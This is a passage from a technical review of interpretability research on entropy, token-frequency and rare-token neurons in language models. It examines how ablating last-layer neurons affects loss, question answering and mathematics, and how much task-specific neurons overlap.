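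$$\ell' \approx \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x+v)}\,\ell$$

This is the halving in the worked example. It can still change the ranking, because the null space is only approximate and LayerNorm adds a learned constant after the division, so that constant doesn't shrink with the rest.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of the same ablation. The total effect (TE) is the loss change already defined, with LayerNorm free to respond. For the direct effect (DE), they ablated the neuron but kept the divisor at its original value:

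$$\mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{x}^{(i)} \text{ divided by } \sigma(x)\big)\big|$$

The quantity $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, where DE is the neuron's direct effect and TE its total effect, estimates how much of the effect passes through LayerNorm's rescaling. In GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect was only a small part of the total.

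About 80 per cent of the effect of entropy neurons passed through LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent did in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. This difference matters because the rare-token studies relied heavily on Pythia. Most of the effect of a Pythia entropy neuron bypasses LayerNorm's rescaling, and that part could change which token ranks first.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence for the mechanism, using GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons reduced entropy by more than 3 per cent and changed the loss by 0.1 per cent. In the version without LayerNorm, ablating the same neurons barely changed the loss, as expected if they act through LayerNorm.

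A small change in average loss can hide larger changes on individual tokens. Stolfo and colleagues examined neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model incorrectly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes". The neuron was active there and reduced the loss, but it didn't supply the right word. A neuron like this can have a large absolute loss change, the measure used to find rare-token neurons, without being responsible for any correct answers.

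### Token frequency neurons

When a model's next-token prediction is uncertain, it can shift towards how common each token is overall. Stolfo and colleagues found this tendency in Pythia-410M, whose output distribution was closer to the token frequencies when its entropy was higher. They then looked for neurons that control this tendency.

They represented frequency as a direction $v$ in the space of logits, with one entry per token, equal to the token's log frequency minus the average log frequency. Moving the logits along $v$ favours common tokens, and moving them the other way favours rare ones. The test resembles the one for entropy neurons. After an ablation changed the logits from $\ell$ to $\ell'$, the researchers restored the part that lay along $v$,

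$$\hat{\ell} = \ell' + \frac{(\ell - \ell')\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

and measured the loss again. If this removed most of the neuron's effect, the neuron had been acting mainly through frequency. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, the share for the clearest cases was about 0.6. It isn't a true percentage, because it turns negative when a neuron's effect through frequency works against its other effects, and both models contained such neurons.

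The best-documented example is neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M. Raising its activation brings the model's output closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron corrects this.

A frequency shift can change the answer, unlike a pure rescaling. This happens most easily when a rare token and a common one have similar logits. A neuron that promotes rare tokens would help when the rare token is correct and hurt when the common token is correct.

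### Are rare-token neurons the same neurons?

None of the three rare-token papers reports how many plateau neurons belong to either group, and no later study seems to have measured the overlap. Two of the three do cite Stolfo and colleagues, and in the first of them Liu and colleagues describe their work as an extension of the research on token frequency neurons.

Some overlap is likely because the loss change used to rank rare-token neurons is the same quantity as the total effect, which includes everything a neuron does through LayerNorm. Neuron 417 is an obvious candidate, since it promotes rare tokens and is in the same model and layer where Liu and colleagues described a plateau. Token frequency neurons that push in opposite directions would also look much like the boosting and suppressing groups in the rare-token papers.

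Entropy neurons alone probably can't account for a plateau of one per cent of last-layer neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, that would be 82 of 8,192 neurons, but later researchers using strict criteria counted only about nine entropy neurons. Nine would still be a large part of a plateau of 15 to 20 neurons, the size Liu reports for other models. The count also depends on how strict the criteria are, since some neurons write only partly into the null space.

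The effect of ablating plateau neurons on a task would depend on how they change the logits. If most of them only rescale the logits, ablating them should have little effect on a model that always picks its most probable token. If they shift logits according to word frequency, ablating them could change answers in which a rare word competes with a common one. If they instead promote particular rare words in particular contexts, the damage could be greater, but it would be confined to answers containing those words.

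### A last-layer neuron acts only through the emitted token

These neurons are also limited by their position in the last MLP block. When a model processes a token, its attention heads read information computed at earlier positions. The last MLP block adds its output to the residual stream after the last attention heads have run, so no attention head can read it. The output goes only to the final LayerNorm and then to the unembedding matrix. Stolfo and colleagues chose the last layer partly because this direct path rules out interactions with other layers.

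When the model generates text one token at a time, its last MLP block affects later steps only through the token the model emits. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this token-by-token loop for three small models of the same general design. If an ablation in the last block changes the probabilities but not the emitted token, every later step starts from the same state as it would have without the ablation.

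For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the answer under the ablated model is

$$\tilde{P}(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \tilde{P}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens already emitted. For any neuron, an ablation can alter every factor in this product. For a last-layer neuron, each factor depends only on the ablation at its own position, and the effects of ablating it at earlier positions have vanished except insofar as they changed the tokens in $y_{<t}$.

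This also means that a last-layer neuron can affect the answer only where the model predicts a token of its reply, starting at the last token of the prompt. A medical question may contain many rare terms, and these may strongly activate rare-token neurons, but the neurons' activity before the last prompt token won't change the answer.

Neurons in earlier layers are not restricted in this way. Xu and colleagues severely harmed performance on mathematics by removing units in layers 2 to 5. Removing those units could change what later layers and later positions computed even when the next token stayed the same, so their result is a poor guide to the damage to expect from removing neurons in the last layer.

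### How the scoring method affects the result

Option-letter scoring depends on the logits at a single position. The model never has to write the rare word contained in option C, so a neuron that promotes that word doesn't affect the choice. Rescaling the logits can't change the result either. A frequency shift could still matter a little, because the letters aren't equally common. If "A" were ten times as frequent as "D", adding 0.25 times log frequency would raise the logit for "A" by 0.58 relative to "D", enough to decide a close question. But that would be a bias towards a letter, unrelated to rare vocabulary.

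Some tests instead compare the probabilities of the complete text of each option. Even rescaling the logits can then change the answer, because each option's score is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose one option has token probabilities of 0.7 and 0.42, and another has 0.3 and 0.95. Their products are 0.294 and 0.285, so the program selects the first. If each step offers only two possible tokens, halving the logits changes the products to 0.278 and 0.322, and the program selects the second. Whether the same neurons seem to matter could therefore depend on the scoring method.

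When a model writes its own answer, the effect of an ablation also depends on how tokens are chosen. Under greedy decoding, the model always emits the most probable token. If an ablation in the last layer leaves the top token unchanged at every position of the original answer, the new answer will be identical, however much the loss has changed. Many top tokens are hard to displace. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, the next most probable token has at most 0.05, so their logits differ by at least 2.9. Ablating one neuron would have to shift the two logits relative to each other by at least that much to change which token is emitted.

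Under sampling, the model draws each token at random according to its probability, so any change in the probabilities can change the answer. Entropy neurons then affect accuracy directly, though they may lower it. In the Quito example, a sampling model answers correctly 71 per cent of the time. If ablating an entropy neuron doubled the logits, this would rise to 88 per cent. Removing such neurons should raise accuracy where the model's most likely answer is right and lower it where the right answer is among the less likely ones.

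A last-layer neuron has many more chances to affect a long worked solution than a one-token answer. Suppose ablating it changes the top token at one position in a thousand, independently each time. Under greedy decoding, the ablation would change 0.1 per cent of one-token answers, but about 26 per cent of 300-token solutions would diverge from the original at some point. At most 26 per cent of the final answers to those longer problems could therefore change, and the real number would probably be much lower, since many substitutions leave the final answer the same.

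A wrong digit is more serious because it becomes part of the input at every later step, and the model may build on it. But the model may also detect that the figures don't agree and correct the mistake. Ablating a last-layer neuron leaves intact all the earlier layers that would detect the inconsistency, so there is some reason to expect recovery. The loss at the position of the error doesn't measure how often each outcome occurs, so this has to be tested separately.

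*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a model depends on the text it has written. In successful reasoning, the model's uncertainty about the final answer, measured as entropy, tends to fall as the solution proceeds. The researchers shuffled the tokens in partial solutions to 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The link between entropy and correctness became much weaker, although the tokens were the same. Shuffling destroys far more than one wrong digit would, so the result doesn't show how often a single error leads to a wrong answer.

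### Entropy neurons on actual tasks

Stolfo and colleagues left question answering and reasoning to future work, as the rare-token papers did later, but they did study the repetition of earlier text, which is relevant to both. Attention heads called induction heads detect a recurring sequence and promote the token that followed last time. When GPT-2 Small was given a passage of 100 tokens twice, it became very confident about the second copy, and most of the six entropy neurons changed their activation markedly. Holding neuron 2378 down to its average activation on the first copy reduced entropy by up to 70 per cent, or by up to 20 per cent for repeated phrases in natural text. The neuron seems to limit the model's confidence when it is copying.

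*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where copying from the context conflicts with what a model learned in training. A typical prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy and ends with "Paris is the capital of" for the model to complete. The model can copy "Italy" from the context, answer "France" from stored knowledge, or produce something else. The researchers mean-ablated each model's entropy neurons as a group, under greedy decoding, and counted how often the source of the answer changed.

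The source changed in only 1.0 per cent of prompts for Phi-1.5, 0.5 per cent for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, 0.3 per cent for GPT-2 and 0.1 per cent for Pythia-1.4B. Tighidet and colleagues emphasise that almost none of 100 random groups of the same size changed it as often, and conclude that the neurons play a significant role. They describe the effect as within the top 1 per cent of random groups across models, but their appendix puts it at the 98th percentile for GPT-2, the 92.5th for Pythia and the 91st for Mistral. Beating random neurons is also an easy test, as it was in the rare-token studies.

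Their more specific claim is that entropy neurons suppress copying. The evidence comes mainly from prompts where the model had originally given neither the remembered answer nor the one in the context. Ablating entropy neurons switched 6.2 per cent of these answers to the context's answer in Llama 3, compared with 0.2 per cent for random groups of neurons. The figures were 2.0 to 3.3 per cent in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Pythia, and zero in Mistral. Switches from the remembered answer to the context's were less common. They occurred in 0.4 per cent of eligible prompts for Phi-1.5, against 0.2 per cent for random groups, and never for GPT-2 or Pythia. Mistral was the only model where they were clearly more frequent than in the controls, at 2.2 per cent against 0.6. In most of these models, then, entropy neurons rarely determine whether the model gives a remembered fact or a contradictory one from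 the prompt.

The result depended heavily on the replacement value. In Llama 3, setting the neurons to about three standard deviations above their average changed the source of the answer in 99.5 per cent of prompts instead of 0.5 per cent. In GPT-2, using each neuron's most common value instead of its average raised the figure from 0.3 to 93.8 per cent. Forcing entropy neurons to certain values can evidently disrupt answers, but this doesn't show how much answers depend on the neurons' normal variation.

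*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) examines why entropy is an unreliable sign of made-up answers in question answering with retrieved documents, where a good answer often repeats wording from the source. Induction heads were more active in answers that the documents supported, and most entropy neurons in the models examined tended to be more active along with them. Ablating five induction heads reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in all three models tested. This suggests that entropy neurons can make a correct answer look doubtful.

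The researchers then mean-ablated 30 entropy neurons while the models answered questions from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. Entropy fell consistently, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it. This is good evidence that a role found in next-token prediction, in this case adjusting confidence, can carry over to question answering. However, the experiment did not measure how many answers were correct. Even if every answer stayed the same, the change in entropy would matter for a system that uses entropy to decide which answers to flag.

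Entropy neurons also seem to remain after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified ten entropy neurons in each model from the size and direction of their weights, and found that the sets before and after post-training overlapped heavily. This overlap makes it more plausible that findings from models such as Pythia apply to the models people use for questions and mathematics. However, the evidence concerns weights rather than behaviour, and rare-token neurons may be less stable.

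Confidence in the logits also differs from the confidence a model expresses in words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats entropy and token frequency neurons as a form of output calibration, separate from the process by which a model estimates its own certainty while answering. The structure of the network supports this distinction. If a last-layer neuron flattens the probabilities as the model writes "Quito", and the user then asks how sure it is, the attention heads have access only to the word "Quito" and whatever the earlier layers computed, not to the flattening.

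## Are rare tokens where question answering and mathematics go wrong?

A neuron that mainly affects rare tokens is likely to matter for a task only where the model has to write rare tokens. Most of the research concerns obscure facts, which a model can often state without using any rare tokens. Language models make more mistakes about obscure people, places and events, but this doesn't necessarily mean that rare-token neurons are important for answering questions.

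### Rare facts in common tokens

Tokenizers reserve whole tokens for strings that occur often, so a model usually has to assemble an unusual name from pieces. Suppose a tokenizer splits the invented surname "Stonebridger" into "Stone", "bridge" and "r". The pieces are common even though the name is rare. *LAMB* (2026), which presents a language model for Latin, notes that the pieces of a split name also occur in ordinary words, and that only their combination identifies the name.

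An obscure question can also have a common word as its answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, which is also an everyday word. A simpler case is a question about what colour shirts a little-known football club wears, where the answer is the single token "red". The model needs a rare fact to answer, but "red" is one of the most common adjectives in English.

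Some tokens are rare although they refer to familiar things. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) can count lower-case "fred" as a rare token because tokenizers distinguish capital letters. Its examples also include "toujours", French for "always", because the token counts come from English Wikipedia articles.

It isn't clear that splitting a name into several tokens makes it harder for a model to handle. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), lists this splitting among the reasons why models lose rare knowledge. But in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), models had more trouble with Arabic place names stored as one token than with those split into several, especially when the one-token name was also an ordinary Arabic word.

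There is still a connection between obscure names and token loss. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures how familiar a name $e$ is to a model by the average log-probability of its $L$ tokens, without any question around it:

$$\mathrm{Fam}(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log P(t_\ell \mid t_{<\ell})$$

Across 22 models, this score had an average correlation of 0.70 with the number of visits to the entity's Wikipedia page. *TailNLG* (2026) also found higher perplexity for little-known entities than for well-known ones. But both measures combine the effects of rare tokens and unusual sequences. "Stonebridger" would get a low score because "r" seldom follows "Stonebridge", not because "r" is rare.

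Liu and colleagues selected their neurons by the corpus frequency of the token to be predicted, so on their account these neurons have no obvious role in writing either "Stonebridger" or "red". The neurons might have a role if they respond to uncertainty instead of rarity, a rival explanation suggested by Balogh's results.

### The number of documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the main entity in a question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered 25 per cent of trivia questions that had about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent of those that had about 10,000.

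To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions with few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. People who could see the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not simply harder.

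Kandpal and colleagues also counted all documents that mentioned the answer, whether or not they mentioned the question's main entity. This count correlated with accuracy across all questions, but not across those whose main entity and answer appeared together fewer than five times. If unfamiliar answer words were the main obstacle, models should have done better on these questions when the answer was mentioned often. The result suggests that models mostly lacked the link between the two entities rather than the vocabulary for the answer, although low accuracy on these questions makes any correlation harder to detect.

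Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, reached a similar result with more careful counting. They trained small models on a copy of English Wikipedia in which they had labelled every mention they could find of each entity, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. The accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter model correlated more closely with the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer than with mentions of either alone. The form of the mention also seemed to matter a little. Among frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had a somewhat higher share of training passages that named both entities outright. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that fact frequency predicts recall across several languages, and that the relationship appears early in training.

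Gottesman and colleagues tested their models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced to cover obscure subjects. That paper measured a subject's popularity by monthly visits to its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15 per cent and the far larger GPT-3 scored only 19 per cent.

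Popularity mattered much less for questions about countries, where models could often guess the answer from the subject's name. On questions with few possible answers, such as those about colours, models often gave the most common answer, for example "red". Here the frequency of the answer itself probably does matter. A token frequency neuron that promotes rarer words could make a model less likely to give the most common answer, though not necessarily more likely to give the right one.

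These results also limit what an experiment on Pythia could show. According to Gottesman and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B correctly answered 67 per cent of the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often occur together, but only 8.7 per cent of all the questions. Most of PopQA is about obscure subjects, and the model already answers so few of those questions correctly that an ablation could hardly lower its accuracy on rare facts.

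### Newer models often have the fact but don't retrieve it

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both leading models when the study appeared in February 2026, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of them. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, which now looks too high.

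They count a fact as encoded if the model gets more than half of its attempts right on either of two tests. In one, the model continues the original Wikipedia passage from just before the answer, and in the other, it answers a question placed after the same passage. They count a fact as known if the model gets more than half of its attempts right on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two of these questions ask for the object of the fact, and two ask for its subject.

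Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. When it could reason before answering, it recalled another 20.1 per cent of the rare facts and another 11.3 per cent of the popular ones.

The strictness of the definitions may exaggerate this contrast. If the four questions were independent, pass rates of 96 and 89 per cent on each question would mean that 85 and 63 per cent of facts passed all four, almost exactly the gap observed. With the same pass rates on two independent encoding tests, 99.8 and 98.8 per cent would pass at least one. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion must be smaller, but the scoring probably explains some of the difference between encoding and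 recall.

Even so, this counts against the idea that rare tokens are the main obstacle. The models could nearly always write the answer when continuing a Wikipedia passage, which is ordinary next-token prediction. The answer's frequency in the training text is the same when a user asks for it in a question, so rarity alone can't explain why a model writes it in one setting and not in the other. Presumably something earlier in the computation fails to retrieve it, though a last-layer neuron could still contribute to the failure, since it receives a different vector in each case.

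An entity's popularity affects recent models differently. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures both recall, the share of reference facts that a model produced, and precision, the share of its claims that were correct. Between the least and most popular entities, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Both rose for DeepSeek V3.2, and neither changed much for Llama 4 Scout.

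A model can also give wrong answers about a popular subject because it has learned so much about that subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers based on real associations with the subject from false answers with no such basis. The baseless answers made up 94 per cent of responses about the least popular subjects and 34 per cent of responses about the most popular. The false answers based on real associations arose mainly with popular subjects.

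One study, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), does look at the correct token itself. It takes wrong answers that models gave with a probability of at least 0.95 and reports where the first token of the correct answer stood in the model's ranking of the whole vocabulary. For Mistral-7B, that token's median rank was 6 on TriviaQA, whose questions cover better-known facts, and 42 on PopQA. It was outside the top 100 in about 35 per cent of the PopQA errors.

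These are large gaps for a single neuron to close. If the wrong first token had a probability of 0.95, a token in 42nd place could have at most 0.0012, so its logit would be at least 6.7 lower than the wrong token's. A low rank also shows only that the token was unlikely in that context, so it could be a common word such as "red".

### Rare numbers and uncertain steps

An uncommon number in a mathematics problem, like "Stonebridger", is likely to be made of common tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of at most three digits, so 738291 becomes "738" and "291". There are only 1,110 such groups (ten single digits, 100 pairs and 1,000 triples), and few of them are likely to be rare.

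Some numbers occur more often than others in training data, and this clearly affected early models. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared accuracy on arithmetic and similar problems with the frequency of the numbers involved. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. This is hard to explain if the models were applying a general method of calculation.

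The gap is easier to explain if the models were partly relying on memorised results, which would make it another effect of rare facts. A number that appears often in training data, such as 24, probably also appears in more sums there. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the gap may not be as large today.

TIDE provides some newer, indirect evidence about numbers. Jaiswal and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model pairs of sentences that differed only in one item, such as the year 1847 or 1849, and measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the two. The distance was small through most of the layers. For numbers, unlike the other kinds of pair, it was still notably small at the end.

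They point out that this limits what an MLP can do with the two inputs. If the vectors are at most $\delta$ apart, and the MLP can magnify a difference by a factor of at most $L$, its outputs are at most $L\delta$ apart. If the task requires outputs that differ by $C$, then

$$\text{larger of the two errors} \;\geq\; \frac{C - L\delta}{2}$$

The bound is correct, but it matters only if $L\delta$ is smaller than $C$. Jaiswal and colleagues didn't test the model on any calculations or measure how far apart the outputs would have to be for arithmetic. A small distance between two vectors may be enough to distinguish them.

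Other researchers have studied which tokens determine how a worked solution develops. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They updated the models using only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, where the probabilities were most spread out over possible next tokens. This worked about as well as using every token in an 8-billion-parameter model, and better in a 32-billion-parameter model. Using only the other 80 per cent worked much worse.

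The high-entropy tokens tended to be words like "however", "since" and "suppose", after which the solution could go in different directions. These are ordinary words, and they were useful because they had low probability in context, not because they were rare in the corpus. The finding is about which tokens are most useful for training, so it doesn't establish that wrong solutions usually go wrong at these points. If they do, entropy neurons would be better candidates than rare-token neurons, at least when the model samples its words.

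### Changing the loss on rare tokens

A more direct approach is to change how well a model predicts rare words and see how its scores change. Chung and Kim (2025) did this in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* by training otherwise identical models with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. In an 85-million-parameter model, the largest vocabulary increased the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.18 to 13.40. It lowered the loss on the 2,500 most common words by about 0.1, and because these words make up most of the text, the overall loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136.

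Chung and Kim report that accuracy on downstream tasks also improved. They attribute this to the vocabulary of the tests, in which the same common words make up about 75 per cent of the tokens. A model can therefore get considerably worse at rare words while its benchmark results improve.

This may reflect the benchmarks as much as the models. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) presents a test built around rare words, and models with smaller vocabularies did better on it, which fits Chung and Kim's result. Scores on BLiMP, a widely used grammar test that concentrates on frequent words, showed no clear trend with vocabulary size. A standard evaluation could easily miss damage to the prediction of rare words.

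TIDE instead tries to improve the handling of rare tokens. A transformer normally looks up a vector for each input token once, before the first layer. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that the vectors of rare tokens get too little training, because each is updated only when its token appears. A token that makes up a fraction $f$ of the text gets about $fN$ updates over $N$ training tokens. With 200 billion training tokens, that is about 1,660 updates for a token that occurs once in 120 million, and more than a billion for the most common ones. The argument is weaker for models such as GPT-2 that use the same vectors for input and output, since the output side trains every vector at every step.

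TIDE adds $K$ "memory blocks", each of which is another table with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Every layer receives a weighted mixture of these vectors on top of its usual computation:

$$h = \tilde{h} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k M_k(v)$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the residual stream after attention (rescaled before it enters the MLP), $v$ is the token at that position, and $M_k(v)$ is its vector in block $k$. The layer computes the weights $\alpha_k$ from the context, and an extra empty block lets it ignore the others.

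Increasing the number of memory blocks from 0 to 24 in a 1-billion-parameter model reduced the loss on rare tokens by 0.421, from 6.671 to 6.250 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The loss on common tokens fell by only 0.075 nats. Jaiswal and colleagues also tested the models on eight benchmarks without worked examples and reported the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | No memory blocks | 24 memory blocks | Change |
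|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 37.5 | 38.9 | +1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.4 | 66.3 | +1.9 |
| BoolQ | 61.7 | 69.5 | +7.8 |
| HellaSwag | 63.9 | 66.3 | +2.4 |
| LAMBADA | 64.6 | 66.4 | +1.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 37.6 | 37.2 | −0.4 |
| PIQA | 74.9 | 77.3 | +2.4 |
| SciQ | 86.9 | 87.2 | +0.3 |
| Average | 61.4 | 63.7 | +2.3 |

The largest gain came on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. "Yes" and "no" are very common words, so this gain is weak evidence that the two results are connected. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 62 per cent, so the original model may not have been doing the task at all. Without BoolQ, the average gain is 1.4 points.

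Accuracy also doesn't closely track rare-token loss as memory blocks are added. Two blocks gave about 55 per cent of the improvement in rare-token loss, but only about a quarter of the eventual gain in accuracy on the seven benchmarks other than BoolQ. These differences are small enough that some of them could be due to chance.

Rare tokens may be too scarce to explain the gains. Jaiswal and colleagues classified the least frequent 30 per cent of distinct tokens as rare, and none of these occurred more than 20 times in about 120 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so at most one token in 650 was rare. At that rate, an improvement of 0.421 nats on rare tokens lowers the average loss by less than 0.001. The smaller improvement on common tokens lowers the average loss far more, and it could have raised the scores by itself. Jaiswal and colleagues didn't compare accuracy on questions with and without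 rare tokens, which would be necessary to separate the two effects.

TIDE also makes the model much larger. Each block stores a vector of 2,048 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens, so 24 blocks add 6.3 billion parameters to a model that began with about 1 billion. Looking up a vector takes little computation, but together the vectors can hold a lot of information. The comparison model had no additional parameters, so the extra capacity might have helped wherever it was placed. None of the eight benchmarks tests mathematics.

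TIDE changes what the model receives about the token it is reading, whereas rare-token neurons affect the token it is about to write. They also act in different places in the model. When Jaiswal and colleagues removed the memory signal from the first layer of a trained model, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent. Removing it from any one of layers 4 to 12 raised perplexity by less than about 2 per cent.

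Something like specialisation did appear in the last layer, where one of eight blocks received a weight of about 0.31 for the rarest tokens and almost none for common ones. But Jaiswal and colleagues had built this model with separate tables to select from, whereas an ordinary last layer has only its MLP neurons. They didn't examine individual neurons in either model.

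## Do different tasks rely on different neurons?

A ranking of neurons by their importance on web text would be a good guide to mathematics only if the language model used many of the same neurons for both. Several groups have compared neurons across tasks within one model. In the largest comparison, tasks shared many of their most important neurons with tasks of the same kind but few with tasks of other kinds.

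### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language (mostly grammar), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as what someone feels). They took the domains from neuroscience, which associates each with a different network in the human brain. They studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

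Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer. For example, "132 - 129 =" has the answer 3 and "130 - 129 =" has the answer 1. The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the right answer:

$$a_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

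Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each prompt, and $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the alternative. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to that difference. The researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the examples in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

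Tasks in different domains share far fewer neurons than tasks in the same domain, but still more than chance would predict. Overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both tasks' sets divided by the number in either, averaged 12.9 per cent within a domain and 3.0 per cent across domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that is about 457 shared neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random sets of that size drawn from two million neurons would share about two. Even if both tasks drew all their neurons from the same tenth of the network, they would share only about 20 by chance.

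The researchers then tested the neurons by ablation. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of neurons selected for another task with those neurons' activations on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost on same domain (points) | Accuracy lost on other domains (points) |
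|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language neurons were the most selective, while ablating formal reasoning neurons reduced performance the most. Ablating the neurons of other domains lowered performance on the language tasks by only 0.4 points, which rules out the possibility that these tasks are simply fragile. Neurons from other domains are also a much better control than random neurons, because every set was the same size and the researchers had selected each one for its strong effect on some task.

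The overall average somewhat overstates the effect in most domains, because formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If all four domains counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning, the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

The ablation method matters even more. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas the mean ablation used in the rare-token studies only removes a neuron's variation. Han and colleagues compared the two methods in Qwen2.5-32B. Switching to mean ablation reduced the loss within a domain from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. The neurons were still selective, because the loss on other domains was only about 0.6 points.

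In that model, mean-ablating the 0.1 per cent of neurons most important for one physical task (about 1,770 neurons) lowers performance on other physical tasks by less than two points. Mean-ablating a few dozen rare-token neurons could therefore easily have an effect on task performance that is too small to detect.

### The training objective doesn't settle a neuron's role

All 46 tasks are next-token predictions. The model produces "are" after "The keys" and "3" after "132 - 129 =" by the same procedure, and pre-training uses the same loss for both, yet the most important neurons for each are mostly different. A neuron that matters for next-token prediction on web text therefore doesn't necessarily matter for arithmetic. The loss change on web text is an average over many kinds of prediction, so a neuron could have a high average because it helps with grammar, even if it contributes nothing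 to arithmetic.

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They counted a pair as correct only if the model ranked the right answer higher for both prompts, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance. GPT-2 got 77 per cent of the language pairs right, but 3 per cent of the formal reasoning pairs, 5 per cent of the physical and 9 per cent of the social. It scored below chance on reasoning because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts.

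GPT-2's neurons showed a division between language and the other tasks, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them, but only 1.57 times without the language tasks. The researchers conclude that the finer divisions depend on the model being able to do the tasks. That is plausible, although GPT-2 Small is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and has had no instruction tuning.

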